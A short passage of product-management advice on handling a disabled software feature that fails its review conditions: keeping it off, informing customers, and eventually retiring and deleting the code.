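If the feature fails any of the four conditions on the review date, the developer should keep it off, set a new date, and tell customers what is still missing. After two or three failed reviews, the developer should tell customers clearly that the feature will not return, so they can stop waiting and move to an alternative. The developer can then delete the code, which also prevents anyone from turning it back on by mistake.
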